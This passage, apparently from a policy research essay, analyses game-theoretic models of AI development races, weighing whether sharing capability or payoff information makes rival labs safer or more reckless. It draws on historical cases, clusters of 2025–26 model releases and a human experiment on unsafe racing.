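Having no information is the safest condition in every row, but developers can't choose it. Armstrong and colleagues thought this condition described AI research in 2013, when nobody knew how hard AI would be to build. A company that constantly tests its own models knows a good deal about its own capability, so the relevant choice is between keeping that information private and making it public.

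### Luck and the chance to respond

In this model the team with the higher score always wins, even if it is ahead by a hair. Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023), in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, add luck to a version with two states. A state that leads by some amount in score wins with probability

1 / (1 + exp(−m × lead)),

where m is decisiveness. A state with a lead of 0.1 wins 52 percent of the time if m is 1, 65 percent if m is 6, and more than 99 percent if m is 50. As m grows without limit, the model turns into the one by Armstrong and colleagues.

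The effect of luck is easiest to see when both states know they are exactly tied. If one state cuts its safety by a small amount, its chance of winning rises by m/4 times that amount. Winning instead of losing is worth e times the safety level, but the cut adds danger to the half of races the state would have won anyway. The gain and the loss are equal at a safety level of 2/(me). With enmity e at 0.9, tied states are fully safe until m reaches 2.2, and their safety level then falls to 0.37 at m = 6 and 0.11 at m = 20.

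Tied rivals who know they are tied therefore become much safer as luck becomes more important. States that know only their own capability respond less, because they must allow for many possible gaps, and in most of those a small cut in safety would not change the winner. In the case Emery-Xu and colleagues plot, with µ = 1.44 and enmity of 0.9, private information is more dangerous when m is below 6, and public information is more dangerous when m is above 6.

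However, high decisiveness alone doesn't make openness harmful. In a perfectly decisive race with the same µ and enmity, Armstrong and colleagues' formulas give a risk of about 0.495 whether information is private or public, so the difference that appears above m = 6 eventually disappears. With µ at 3, capability matters more, and the risk is 0.13 with private information and 0.27 with public.

Emery-Xu and colleagues also consider races in which the loser can cause a disaster, for example by testing its own unsafe system. This makes both states more careless, because each gets only part of the benefit of its own caution. If both contribute equally to the risk and enmity is 0.9, safety in the no-information condition falls by up to 45 percent. This version fits AI developers better, since a company that comes second still trains and tests dangerous models.

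In a plain-language summary, Emery-Xu, Park and Trager point out that top AI labs regularly published results about their capabilities but still invested significantly in safety, contrary to what Armstrong and colleagues would predict. This is weak evidence, because a lab can publish results about an old system and say nothing about its next one. Emery-Xu, Park and Trager also warn against relying too heavily on any one model, including their own.

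In both models, each player chooses its safety level once, so information can show a player where it stands but can't help it respond to what a rival does later. Fudenberg and Koh's *Cooperating against Catastrophe* models firms that can adjust their speed continually, and finds that openness about capability matters for restraint mainly when the danger is moderate. Firms can't sustain restraint when the danger is very low, however quickly they discover each other's progress, whereas they can sustain it when the danger is high enough, even if they discover that progress after long delays. Capability data is therefore more useful to rivals who can still change speed than to rivals who have already committed to a release.

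### Missiles, satellites and bombs

Emery-Xu and colleagues illustrate their results with four cases, one for each combination of public or private information with a small or large gap, but some fit the model better than others.

The missile race of the 1950s is an example of private information and a large gap. In October 1957, the Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev boasted that his factories were "turning out missiles like sausages". The US Air Force privately estimated that the Soviet Union might have hundreds of missiles as early as 1959, and the United States hurried to build its own. In 1961, when the United States had 40 missiles, it learned that the Soviet Union had 4.

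The United States plausibly took risks because it thought it was behind, as did participants in *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026). But the United States had been misled, and no state in the model can make false claims. The United States also had more than 1,000 missiles by 1965, four years after learning that it was far ahead. The number of missiles doesn't measure safety, but this is not how one would expect a state to behave after learning that it had room to slow down.

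Sputnik is a better example. The United States had underestimated the Soviet satellite programme, and President Eisenhower had given the American one low priority. After the Soviet launch in October 1957, he made it a priority again. A test failed in December, and the United States launched a satellite in January 1958. Discovering that its rival was close, and even slightly ahead, seems to have made the United States hurry. But the race to be first was already over, and a failed satellite launch mostly harms the country that attempts it, whereas a disaster in the model harms both sides.

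Emery-Xu and colleagues use South Africa as their example of private information and a small gap. South Africa began its nuclear weapons programme in 1971, assembled its first bomb in 1979 and had built five more by 1990, all in secret. They credit the secrecy with avoiding a race, and they may be right that an open programme would have alarmed other countries. But the gap is much harder to see as small, since the superpowers had vastly larger arsenals and no obvious rival was about to build a bomb first.

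The fourth case is the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty. Countries such as Argentina and Brazil could have built weapons but chose not to. Emery-Xu and colleagues attribute this restraint to public knowledge of how far behind the countries were. But the treaty also gave members access to peaceful nuclear technology, and a weapons programme would have risked retaliation. Both changed the countries' payoffs, so information may have had little to do with their restraint.

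Emery-Xu and colleagues use the first atomic bomb to illustrate decisiveness. In 1939 and 1940, estimates of how much uranium-235 a bomb needed ranged from one pound to 44 tons, and scientists in several countries still published important results. By 1942 the estimates had narrowed, and the United States could predict fairly well when it would have a bomb. It enormously increased its spending and went ahead with the first test, even though the physicist Edward Teller had worried that a nuclear explosion might ignite the atmosphere.

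Fear that Germany would build an atomic bomb helped start the Manhattan Project. Albert Einstein later said that he would have done nothing for the bomb had he known Germany would fail to build one. Yet the project kept taking unnecessary risks even after it was clear that Germany would lose the war, according to a book by Daniel Ellsberg that Emery-Xu and colleagues cite. Better information about a rival may do little to stop a large project that has already begun.

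### Both models assume that everyone knows the payoffs

In both models, all players mind losing equally (they have the same enmity) and share the same view of disaster, and they know this in every information condition. They can learn only about capabilities, so any finding from these models that public information is dangerous applies only to shared capability data.

Emery-Xu and colleagues find that when enmity is higher, both states choose lower safety levels, or at least no higher ones, whatever they know about capabilities. Enmity can be high because the states are already rivals, or because the technology would greatly change the balance of power. The United States would presumably have taken fewer risks if Britain rather than Germany had been its competitor for the bomb. But both sides know the level of enmity in all of these races, so the finding doesn't show how a race with secret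 enmity would differ from one where it is public.

The paper also varies how much each state minds a disaster, assuming that democracies mind more than autocracies do. A democracy then chooses a lower safety level against an autocracy than against another democracy, because it expects the autocracy to cut corners. This suggests that learning a rival's payoffs could make a careful developer less careful. But the paper again doesn't compare cases where these attitudes are secret with cases where they are public.

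A small extension of Armstrong and colleagues' model gives some idea of how disclosing enmity would affect a race. Suppose everyone knows that the leader is 0.4 ahead, but the leader doesn't know whether the second team is hostile (e = 1) or mild (e = 0.3). The leader, whose own enmity is 1, chooses its safety level first, and the second team then decides whether to overtake. A mild team lets even a fully safe leader win, while a hostile team overtakes any leader whose safety level is above 0.4.

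If half of all second teams are hostile and the leader can't tell which kind it faces, it does best by being fully safe. It beats the mild teams, but the hostile ones overtake it with safety levels just under 0.6, and the overall chance of disaster is about 20 percent. If the leader could tell them apart, it would lower its safety level to 0.4 against the hostile teams, and the chance of disaster would rise to 30 percent. If four fifths of second teams are hostile, a leader that can't tell them apart chooses a safety level of 0.4 against everyone, and letting it know which kind it faces lowers the chance of disaster from 60 to 48 percent.

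Disclosing enmity therefore helps a suspicious leader but can make a trusting one more dangerous, as in the simple games with hidden types. This effect does not depend on revealing that the race is close, since everyone in the example already knows the gap.

Disclosing a fear of disaster could have a different effect from disclosing the gap. In Armstrong and colleagues' model, a developer that fears disaster has lower enmity, so disclosing that fear would reassure a leader. In Tan's preemption race, the shared loss cancels out, so disclosing its size wouldn't slow anyone down. Armstrong and colleagues' model is the better guide if a developer can make its own system safer by taking longer, and Tan's is better if the danger is the same whoever deploys.

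*Racing to Ruin* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) comes closer to modelling hidden motives. Each of two firms is either "rational" and would stop if its rival did, or "crazy" and never stops. A firm learns that its rival has stopped only after a delay. Two rational firms can stop on the same date, but each is tempted to carry on until it has confirmed that the other has stopped. Faster news makes waiting for confirmation more attractive, so it can prevent the firms from stopping together. If news becomes faster still, a firm can stop first and rely on a rational rival to follow.

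In one example, each firm thinks there is only an 8 percent chance that its rival is rational. The firms can stop together if news takes more than about 2.3 periods to arrive on average, and stopping first makes sense if it takes less than about 0.6. At delays between those two values, every equilibrium ends in disaster.

Firms would learn what type of rival they face from a shared payoff model, whereas news that a rival has stopped is information about its actions. With the same numbers, two firms that know they are both rational always stop eventually if news takes less than 15 periods to arrive, so disclosing their types would remove the range in which disaster is certain. Disclosure would also do no harm in this model, because if either firm never stops, disaster is inevitable whatever the other knows.

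Economists have also studied contests in which players don't know what a prize is worth. Kovenock, Morath and Münster (2015), in *Information Sharing in Contests*, find that an agreement between firms to share what they know lowers expected effort when their values of winning are unrelated, and raises it when winning is worth the same to all of them. AI developers' payoffs depend both on the size of the market, which is largely common to them, and on their dislike of particular rivals, which is personal. Developers might therefore slow a race by disclosing their enmity and speed it up by disclosing their estimates of the market.

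Einy, Moreno and Shitovitz (2015) also find that the effect of information depends on what it is about. They study contests in which the value of the prize and the cost of effort are the same for every player, but players may not know them exactly. Under one condition on how quickly the cost rises with effort, more information lowers effort if the value of the prize is uncertain and raises it if the cost of effort is uncertain. The value of the prize is part of a payoff, and the cost of effort resembles capability. Neither study includes a disaster, so effort is at best a rough stand-in for danger, but they give a reason to expect information about payoffs and information about capabilities to have different effects.

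A policy can also lower enmity directly. Under a windfall clause, developers promise to give away part of any enormous profits from AI. If a firm with enmity of 0.8 pledges half its prize to causes it values 60 percent as much as its own profits, its effective enmity falls to 0.5 under Bova and colleagues' formula. With a gap of 0.2, the leader's safety level rises from 0.25 to 0.4. The pledge produces this gain, although a payoff model could help identify causes that rivals value.

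### How a payoff forecast reveals capability

A shared payoff model could still reveal capabilities by accident. A forecast of what Birch will do depends on Birch's payoffs and capability, so a reader who knows the payoffs can infer the capability from the forecast.

In Abraham and colleagues' model, rushing when a rival holds is worthwhile only if (0.5 − x)(A − B) is greater than c, where x is the chance that the rival still comes first. Suppose the shared model gives Birch's payoffs as A = 10, B = 2 and c = 3, and forecasts that Birch will rush even if Alder holds. Alder can work out that x must be below one eighth, so Birch must think that rushing for a few months would leave Alder little chance of coming first. The forecast therefore gives Alder information about capability.

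Forecasts of teams' safety levels can reveal their exact capabilities. In the earlier example, two teams have capabilities of 1.6 and 1.5. If each knows only its own capability, they choose safety levels of 0.8 and 0.75. If a model published these two forecasts, each team could calculate the other's capability, since everyone knows that enmity is 1. Once both teams learned that they were only 0.1 apart, the leader would lower its safety level to 0.1, making the forecasts wrong.

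Publishing only how much developers value final outcomes would reveal less about who is ahead. For example, rivals can't infer who is ahead from the fact that Birch values a safe win by Alder 60 percent as much as its own. But regular updates might reveal this. If Birch's published payoffs stay the same while its forecast release date moves from June to March, rivals will conclude that its system is ahead of schedule. Payoffs that include money can also reveal progress, because the value of an early release may jump when a developer has something good to release.

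The model's operator can't solve this problem by withholding forecasts only when rivals are close, because developers would soon learn that a withheld forecast meant a close race. The operator would have to follow a fixed rule, such as never forecasting dates, and accept that rivals who are far apart would lose some useful reassurance.

### Is frontier AI a decisive race?

The danger from leaked capabilities depends partly on decisiveness, which nobody has measured for frontier AI. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* has a similar parameter for how much an earlier arrival improves a lab's chance of winning the commercial prize. At the fitted value of 0.075 per month, a lab six months ahead of two tied rivals has a 44 percent chance of winning, and a lab a year ahead has a 55 percent chance, compared with 33 percent if all three are level. The fitted value isn't evidence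 about how long real leads last.

In the case Emery-Xu and colleagues plot, openness becomes harmful when m, the effect of giving up all safety, reaches 6. As a rough conversion, m equals the monthly parameter multiplied by the number of months that full safety would delay a lab. At 0.075 per month, m reaches 6 only if that delay is 80 months. But if a one-month lead gave a lab a 90 percent chance of beating a single rival, a delay of less than three months would be enough. Whether openness is harmful therefore depends on how long a lead lasts and how much it improves a lab's chance of winning.

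Commercial evidence from 2026 suggests that leads are short, and Anthropic's revenue kept growing even while it was behind. A small lead doesn't seem to matter much in the market for current models.

Short leads also mean that the rivals are close together. In these models, that is fairly safe when decisiveness is low, but it would become dangerous if decisiveness rose while the gaps stayed small.

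A small gap between rivals is also harmless if no lab can use it to get ahead. In *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, labs that immediately publish all their capability findings slow to the coordinated pace, because no lab can pull ahead when its rivals have whatever it discovers. This stretches the most dangerous period from 18 months to 69. But these labs share the capability itself, whereas a report that Birch is one month behind Alder still leaves Alder with a lead worth defending. Real labs also keep some research private and publish the rest late.

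Decisiveness could rise quickly if AI systems come to do most of the work of building their successors and leads begin to compound as a result. Emery-Xu and colleagues suggest judging how decisive states think a race is by how confidently they predict rapid progress. By that test, developers' beliefs have changed a great deal since 2023, when Emery-Xu and colleagues could still cite experts who thought human-level AI was decades away. The warning in Anthropic's prospectus about faster progress is one sign of this.

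In 2026, the contest for customers in frontier AI is therefore probably not very decisive, but the contest to automate AI research may be close to becoming so. If so, openness about capabilities, including forecasts that reveal them, will become riskier as developers approach that point. This estimate is uncertain because a lead in automated research might also leak or run into shortages of computing power before it could grow.

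Developers may also disagree about whether the race is decisive. Emery-Xu and colleagues note that a state that doesn't think the race is decisive might still cut corners because it believes its rival does. To forecast Birch's behaviour, a shared model would have to include Birch's opinion of how long a lead lasts, which is neither a payoff nor a capability. If Alder then learned from the model that Birch expected a small lead to become permanent, Alder would have a new reason to hurry, even without learning anything about how close Birch was or what Birch wanted.

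## How shared forecasts affect release dates

A developer that expects a small lead to last has a reason to release sooner. Economists have studied how much sooner using models of preemption, which means releasing early only to be ahead of a rival. *Preemption and Rent Equalization in the Adoption of New Technology* (Fudenberg and Tirole, 1985) models two firms that each choose when to adopt a new technology. Each firm gains by waiting, because adoption gets cheaper, but also by going first.

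### When leading pays as much as following

Suppose two rival firms, Alder and Birch, are developing AI systems, and Alder learns when Birch will release. Alder can release just before then, or let Birch go first and release a better system later. If going first is worth more than going second, Alder releases just before Birch. Birch can foresee this and plan to release before Alder, so the date moves earlier. It stops moving when going first is worth the same as going second, because neither firm minds being second.

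Qi (2026), in *Optimal Release Timing of AI Systems*, a preprint that has not been peer reviewed, offers a simple way to put numbers on this. A system's quality rises quickly at first and then more slowly. In the following example, quality after t years of development is 1 − exp(−0.2t) and firms discount future profits at 10 percent a year. A release at time t that captured the whole market would then be worth

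V(t) = exp(−0.1t) × (1 − exp(−0.2t)).

A firm with no rival waits until V reaches its peak of 0.385, at about 5.5 years. With two firms, the first to release gets a share α of the market and the other gets 1 − α. Once one firm has released, the other has no race left to win, so it also waits until 5.5 years. Leading and following therefore pay the same when

αV(t) = (1 − α) × 0.385.

Raising α from 0.55 to 0.70 lowers the value V(t) has to reach from 0.315 to 0.165, so V(t) reaches it at 1.0 years instead of 2.6.

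| First-mover share (α) | First release (years) | Quality at first release | Each firm's payoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.51 | 4.0 | 0.55 | 0.189 |
| 0.55 | 2.6 | 0.41 | 0.173 |
| 0.70 | 1.0 | 0.18 | 0.115 |

If both firms could commit to releasing at 5.5 years and splitting the market equally, each would get 0.192 and quality would be 0.67. A first-mover share of just 51 percent brings the first release forward by a year and a half, because V is almost flat near its peak and a firm loses very little by releasing somewhat early.

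The share α is part of the firms' payoffs because it determines how much first place is worth, while the speed at which quality improves is a capability. In Qi's baseline, quality improves five times as fast as in this example, and the first release comes at 0.38 years when α is 0.70. An early forecast date could therefore mean that developers badly want to be first or that they improve quality quickly.

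*On Preemption in Discrete and Continuous Time* (Steg, 2016) describes the equilibrium that Fudenberg and Tirole found. One firm releases when leading and following have equal payoffs, and the other follows later. Each firm has an even chance of leading, and a simultaneous release at that moment is the worst outcome. Qi claims that both firms release at that moment, but this doesn't fit the payoffs. If both released at 2.6 years in the example with α at 0.55, they would split the market and get 0.157 each, while a firm that let its rival go first would get 0.173. The second release in the example comes 2.9 years after the first if α is 0.55, and 4.5 years after if α is 0.70.

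Qi's claim that a mandatory waiting period before release makes systems worse is also doubtful. Qi argues that firms submit unfinished systems earlier to keep their place in the queue. But in Qi's formulas, the waiting period reduces the payoffs from leading and following by the same proportion. The firms should therefore submit on the same date as before and release the same system later.

### Telling one firm or telling both

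If Alder and Birch both think α is 0.55 and raise their estimate to 0.70 after seeing a shared model's forecast, the first release comes after 1.0 years instead of 2.6. If they start with an exaggerated estimate of 0.70 and the forecast leads them to lower it to 0.55, the first release is delayed from 1.0 years to 2.6.

Neither change happens if only one firm learns the truth. Suppose Alder alone discovers that α is 0.70, and Birch still plans around 2.6 years. Alder has no reason to release at 1.0 because the market is still becoming more valuable, so it waits and releases just before Birch would. Suppose instead that both firms believe α is 0.70, and Alder alone discovers that it is 0.55. Alder would then rather follow, but Birch still releases at 1.0.

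The two firms may also value first place differently. Suppose being first is worth 0.70 of the market to Alder but only 0.55 to Birch, which minds less about coming second. If both know this, the release date depends on Birch, the less eager firm. Alder can wait until just before 2.6 years, because Birch would not want to release first before then. If Alder wrongly believed that Birch was as eager as itself, it might release at 1.0 years, so a shared payoff model that corrected the mistake would allow 1.6 more years of development.

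### Hidden progress and hidden payoffs

In *Preemption Games with Private Information*, Hopenhayn and Squintani (2011) study firms that can't see each other's progress. Each firm's innovation improves in random steps, and the firm can patent it at any time. It does so once the innovation is good enough, but its standard falls over time because the longer a rival goes without patenting, the more likely that rival is to patent soon.

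When progress is public, each firm's fear that its rival will patent first takes full effect at once. Each firm becomes willing to patent a weaker innovation, which makes its rival willing to patent a still weaker one. Hopenhayn and Squintani prove that, under certain conditions, the race lasts longer on average when progress is private. *Potential Competition in Preemption Games* (Bobtcheff and Mariotti, 2010) similarly finds that the losses from preemption tend to be smaller when firms don't know whether they have a rival.

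In Hopenhayn and Squintani's model, each firm knows how much every outcome is worth to its rivals but not how capable they are. The finding that hiding capability delays releases is therefore a reason to be careful with progress reports, but it doesn't show that hiding payoffs would also delay releases.

An invented example suggests that hidden payoffs affect release dates differently. Suppose each developer is equally likely to be eager, with α at 0.70, or patient. A patient developer doesn't care about being first and always waits until 5.5 years. If developers can't tell which kind of rival they face, an eager one picks a random release date from about 2.1 years onwards, because a rival could release just before any date it could predict. The following table gives the average time of the first release.

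| Pair of developers | Types hidden | Types shared |
|---|---|---|
| Both eager | 2.4 years | 1.0 years |
| One eager, one patient | 2.8 years | 5.5 years |
| Both patient | 5.5 years | 5.5 years |
| Average over all pairs | 3.4 years | 4.4 years |

Sharing whether each developer is eager or patient delays the first release by a year on average, because an eager developer that knows its rival is patient can take its time. But two eager developers release much sooner when each knows the other is eager. Such pairs make up a quarter of the total, and their systems are the least finished. Someone worried mainly about the worst releases might prefer to keep this information hidden, even though the first release would then come earlier on average.

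### When both would suffer from a disaster

These models leave out the possibility that an early release causes a catastrophe. In Tan's model, the shared loss from a catastrophe cancels out, so it doesn't affect the release date. In the winner-takes-all version, a developer deploys as soon as the value of AI reaches I/π, where I is the cost of deployment and π is the chance that the system is safe. If I is 10 and π is one half, the threshold is 20, whether a catastrophe would cost 100 or 1,000.

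Fear of disaster can even bring deployment forward if each developer thinks its own system is safer. Suppose Alder puts the chance that its system is safe at 50 percent and the chance that Birch's is safe at 45 percent. Alder then believes that deploying first cuts the risk of disaster by five percentage points. If Alder would lose 100 in a disaster, this reduction is worth 5 to it, and its threshold falls from 20 to 10. If it would lose 200, the threshold falls to zero. Tan calls this extra incentive the saviour premium.

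Birch may believe the same about itself, and they can't both be right. A shared estimate of how safe each system is could remove the premium for at least one of them. But a model of payoffs alone wouldn't provide that estimate, because it is an estimate of ability. If the model showed only that both sides feared a disaster, each would learn that its rival might also want to deploy first to prevent one.

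Tan assumes that the race is already under way and that the rival will deploy if the developer doesn't. Fear of disaster has more influence earlier, when both sides can still choose not to race, as in Abraham and colleagues' model.

### One forecast for everyone

A shared forecast can also synchronise developers' releases, whether or not it speeds them up on average. Suppose each of five developers has a 20 percent chance in a given year of wrongly concluding that its rivals are about to release, and rushes its own release if it does. If they judge independently, there is a 67 percent chance that at least one rushes by mistake, but all five almost never rush in the same year. If they all rely on one forecast with the same error rate, the chance that any of them rushes by mistake falls to 20 percent, but an error makes all five rush together.

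A shared forecast makes mistakes rarer, but each one affects all five developers at once. This is worse than having separate forecasts if five hurried releases are much more dangerous than one. If a single early release would set off the others anyway, the shared forecast is safer because there is one source of false alarms instead of five.

Morris and Shin (2002), in *Social Value of Public Information*, explain why people may rely too heavily on a public signal. In their model, people want their actions to fit the facts and to match what others do. A public signal gives them information about the facts and, because everyone else sees it too, also helps them predict what others will do.

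For example, suppose a public forecast suggests releasing in March, and a developer's own equally reliable research suggests September. A developer that cared only about getting the date right would choose June. If matching its rivals makes up three quarters of what it cares about, the model gives the public forecast a weight of 80 percent, and the developer chooses April. If the forecast is three months too early, it leads all the developers to release about two and a half months too early, and their private research does little to correct the error.

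Morris and Shin find that better public information always helps when nobody has useful private information, but may do harm when people do. The conditions for harm are quite narrow, because in their formula private information has to be more than eight times as precise as the public signal. Precision here is one divided by the variance of the error. The economist Lars Svensson responded with a paper titled *Social Value of Public Information: Morris and Shin (2002) Is Actually Pro Transparency, Not Con*.

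The result is only a rough guide to AI releases. Developers want to be ahead of their rivals rather than level with them, so a forecast that is too early probably has more influence than one that is too late. Also, in the model, a shared error is no worse for society than the same errors made separately, but it may be worse in practice if several unsafe systems come out at once.

### Forecasts that make themselves true

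In the assurance game, where the threshold for holding is 50 percent, both developers hold if they believe a public forecast that holding is 70 percent likely, and both rush if they believe a forecast of 30 percent. A forecaster who knew the developers' payoffs perfectly could therefore announce "both will hold" or "both will rush", and either announcement would come true. Someone checking the forecaster's accuracy could not tell from it that a forecast had caused a race.

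Forecasts have less effect in the example with α. If α is 0.70 and the model forecasts that Birch will release at 2.0 years, Alder releases just before then, so the forecast is wrong. Any forecast of a first release after 1.0 years is self-defeating in the same way. Only a forecast of 1.0 years can be correct, and the first release would have happened then without it.

The difference comes from how long a lead lasts. In the example with α, a developer that is one day ahead keeps the larger share of the market forever. In Fudenberg and Tirole's model, the leader's advantage lasts only until its rival also adopts the technology. They find that if the gain from preemption is small enough, both firms can wait and adopt late, although the early race is also an equilibrium.

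Suppose two developers each earn 12 a year from their existing systems. If one developer releases a new system, that developer earns 19 a year and its rival earns 10. Once the rival also releases, each earns 16 a year. A release costs 80 today, and the cost falls at a rate of 20 percent a year. Future profits are again discounted at 10 percent.

With these payoffs, the developers could either race, with the first release at 3.3 years and the second at 6.9, or both wait until 9.0 years, which is better for both. If one of them decided not to wait, its best release date would be 6.2 years, but its rival would follow nine months later. Such a short lead wouldn't make up for the disadvantages of releasing earlier. A public forecast could therefore lead the developers to either outcome.

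If the leader earned 22 a year instead of 19, it would be worth releasing first at 4.4 years instead of waiting. Both developers would know this, so a forecast that both will wait would no longer be credible. The only remaining equilibrium would be a race, with the first release at 1.1 years.

Robert Aumann gave a general account of such signals in 1974. In what he called a correlated equilibrium, each player receives a signal recommending an action and does best by following it if the others follow theirs. A public recommendation to hold meets this condition in the assurance game but not in the prisoner's dilemma.

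Some signals work only if each developer sees just its own part. Suppose each gets 6 if both hold and 0 if both rush. If only one rushes, it gets 7 and the other gets 2. A mediator chooses at random between "both hold", "only Alder rushes" and "only Birch rushes", and privately tells each developer what to do. If Alder is told to hold, Birch is equally likely to be holding or rushing. Alder expects 4 from holding and 3.5 from rushing, so it obeys. If Alder is told to rush, it knows Birch is holding, and it obeys because it gets 7 from rushing and would get 6 from holding.

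Each developer gets 5 on average, and they never rush together. If each could also see the other's recommendation, a developer would disobey whenever the mediator told both to hold, because it could get 7 by rushing instead of 6 by holding. Full disclosure would then end the restraint, which is one reason to consider restricting who sees a forecast.

A public signal, such as a forecast that both developers will delay, can produce restraint only if a developer would rather wait when it expects its rival to wait. That preference depends on how much the developer could earn from a lead and how soon the rival could respond. The short commercial leads of 2026 favour restraint, but the same forecast would no longer produce it if developers came to expect a lead to grow over time.

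### The record of close releases

On 5 February 2026, OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex and Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.6. Anthropic released Claude Fable 5.1 on 1 September, and OpenAI began rolling out GPT-6 Astra two days later. Qi describes an earlier cluster in November 2025. xAI released Grok 4.1 on 17 November, Google released Gemini 3 Pro the next day, and Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.5 on 24 November. Qi counts these and GPT-5.1 as four models in six days, but GPT-5.1 began rolling out on 12 November, so the four releases span twelve days.

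Major AI releases fall close together by chance more often than one might expect. Suppose four developers each make four major releases a year on random dates. A given pair, such as OpenAI and Anthropic, has about a 4 percent chance of releasing on the same day at least once in a year, but the chance that at least one pair among the four does so is 23 percent. Releases by different developers would fall within two days of each other 1.3 times a year on average. With eight releases each, this would happen about five times a year.

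The dates above include three such pairs in less than a year. With four releases each, three or more pairs would occur by chance in about 15 percent of years. These three attracted attention because they were close, so a fair test would have to count every release, including those with no other release close in time. Developers also tend to avoid weekends and holidays, which makes coincidences more common.

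Preemption between two firms predicts a gap between releases, so it wouldn't explain the clusters, but preemption among more firms can. Argenziano and Schmidt-Dengler (2014) show in *Clustering in N-Player Preemption Games* that if three firms compete hard to avoid being last, the second may have to invest so early that no firm wants to invest even earlier, so the first two invest together.

For example, suppose each of three firms earns 10 a year if it alone has released, 9 if two have, and 4 if all three have. A release costs 120 today, the cost falls at a rate of 20 percent a year, and the discount rate is 10 percent. Two firms release together at 4.3 years and the third waits until 11.0. If the first two earned only 5 a year each after both had released, the releases would come at 4.5, 8.9 and 11.0 years. A cluster of releases could therefore be a sign that being joint first is almost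 as good as being first alone. Delaney (2018) describes another model in which two firms act together or not at all, despite a first-mover advantage, because sharing the market costs them little.

OpenAI's "code red" of December 2025 is better evidence that a developer reacted to a rival than any pair of release dates. According to Qi, Sam Altman declared it internally after Google's Gemini 3 overtook ChatGPT on major benchmarks, and OpenAI moved resources away from planned products to speed up its response. Qi adds, without naming a source, that employees asked for delays and were overruled. OpenAI released GPT-5.2 about ten days later, on 11 December. That is too little time to train a frontier model, so the code red could at most have brought forward the release of a model that was nearly finished. An earlier release still matters for safety, because developers do much of their testing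 in the last weeks before a release.

OpenAI's response to the Chinese developer DeepSeek is harder to interpret. DeepSeek released its R1 model on 20 January 2025, and a week later Altman wrote that OpenAI would "pull up some releases". OpenAI released o3-mini on 31 January, but it had already said in December that the model would arrive around the end of January, so the date isn't evidence that OpenAI sped up the release in response to DeepSeek. OpenAI may have brought other releases forward.

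In both episodes, OpenAI was responding to what a rival had built, so neither shows how developers would react to a forecast based on one another's payoffs.

Dated internal plans would best show whether a release date was a reaction to a rival or a coincidence. If Anthropic chose 5 February as its release date before it knew anything about GPT-5.3-Codex, the date wasn't a reaction to that model. Without such plans, researchers could compare launches that rivals expected with launches that surprised them. Coincidences should be equally common in both groups, but only an expected launch can prompt a rival to release just before it. Researchers could also check whether developers tested their systems for less time before releases that fell close to a rival's.

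Statistical studies of older technologies have often found that firms adopt faster once a rival has adopted. Argenziano and Schmidt-Dengler cite examples involving machine tools, cash machines and supermarket scanners. The studies attributed this to firms learning from their rivals or benefiting from their adoption, but Argenziano and Schmidt-Dengler show that preemption alone could produce the same pattern. A study of AI releases would face this problem too, and it would also have to allow for shared causes, such as a new generation of chips reaching every developer at about the same time. Qi suggests using data on model releases to test the preprint's predictions, but doesn't do so.

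## What experiments and markets show about informed rivals

Game theory suggests that knowing more about each other could lead rivals either to slow down or to speed up. Evidence of how people respond comes from laboratory games, a Danish experiment in publishing prices, and role-playing exercises. None of these tested a shared payoff model, and most involved information about rivals' actions rather than their goals.

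### A race between paired strangers

In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, Elias Fernández Domingos and The Anh Han recruited people online, matched them in pairs and asked each to run a company in a technology race. In every round, both players chose at the same time between safe development, which moved a company forward one step, and unsafe development, which moved it one and a half steps.

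Unsafe development also paid more straight away. If both players were safe, each got 1 unit of experimental money, and if both were unsafe, each got 2. If only one player was unsafe, that player got 2.4 and the other got 0.6. From the fifth round on, each round had a 20 percent chance of being the last, so a race lasted nine rounds on average. The player in front at the end won 100 units, worth £2, and tied players split the prize.

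Only players who won or tied risked a setback, which wiped out everything the player had earned in the race. Those who had been unsafe in every round faced the maximum risk, which was 10, 60 or 90 percent depending on the race. Those who had been unsafe in half the rounds faced half that risk.

These rules produce different games at different risk levels. The table below shows a player's average payoff if both players stick to one action for the whole race.

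| Maximum risk | Both safe | Only this player unsafe | Both unsafe | Only the rival unsafe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 percent | 59 | 109.4 | 61.2 | 5.4 |
| 60 percent | 59 | 48.6 | 27.2 | 5.4 |
| 90 percent | 59 | 12.2 | 6.8 | 5.4 |

The payoffs are ordered as in Deadlock when the maximum risk is 10 percent and as in the assurance game when it is 60 or 90 percent. But players could switch between safe and unsafe actions, which gave them a better option than always choosing one. In a nine-round race with a maximum risk of 90 percent, a player who was unsafe just once against an always-safe rival would win by half a step, with a 10 percent risk and an expected payoff of about 99. So even players who disliked the risk had a strong reason to be slightly less safe than their rival.

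Domingos and Han registered their main predictions before collecting the data. They expected players to choose safely more often when the maximum risk was 90 percent than when it was 60 percent. They also expected unsafe choices to depend on a player's attitude to risk, which they measured beforehand by asking each player to pick one of six gambles. The data supported neither prediction. From the second round on, players made the unsafe choice about 56 percent of the time at both risk levels. When the maximum risk was 10 percent, a level they added after seeing the first results, players made the unsafe choice 64 percent of the time.

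The better-known results come from exploratory analyses of 2,888 decisions by 338 people. Players were more likely to be unsafe in the round after their rival had been unsafe. For players who had just been safe themselves, a rival's unsafe move multiplied the odds of an unsafe choice by 1.83 (coefficient 0.607, p = 0.002), which would raise an even chance to 65 percent. The type of statistical model that Domingos and Han had registered in advance gives a weaker link, with the odds multiplied by 1.33 (p = 0.057).

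The evidence about falling behind is weaker. When both players had just been safe, each step a player was behind multiplied the odds of an unsafe choice by 1.34 (p = 0.048). The effect is no longer significant if the analysis leaves out the player's first move (p = 0.113). Among players who had just been unsafe, the effect slightly reverses, with those in front more likely to be unsafe again. The paper's title is based on this result, which therefore needs to be replicated.

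Even the link with the rival's last move may not be causal. Two players who provoked each other in the second round might both still be making unsafe choices in the sixth, regardless of what either did in the fifth.

All players knew the payoff rules, and after each round they saw both players' moves, progress and accumulated risk. Only the maximum risk varied. The experiment is therefore evidence of how people react to moves they can see, but it can't show what would have happened if they had learned more about each other's payoffs or capabilities. To test that, a researcher could privately assign each player either prisoner's dilemma or assurance payoffs, then tell the players in only half the pairs which kind their rival had.

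### Language models in the same race

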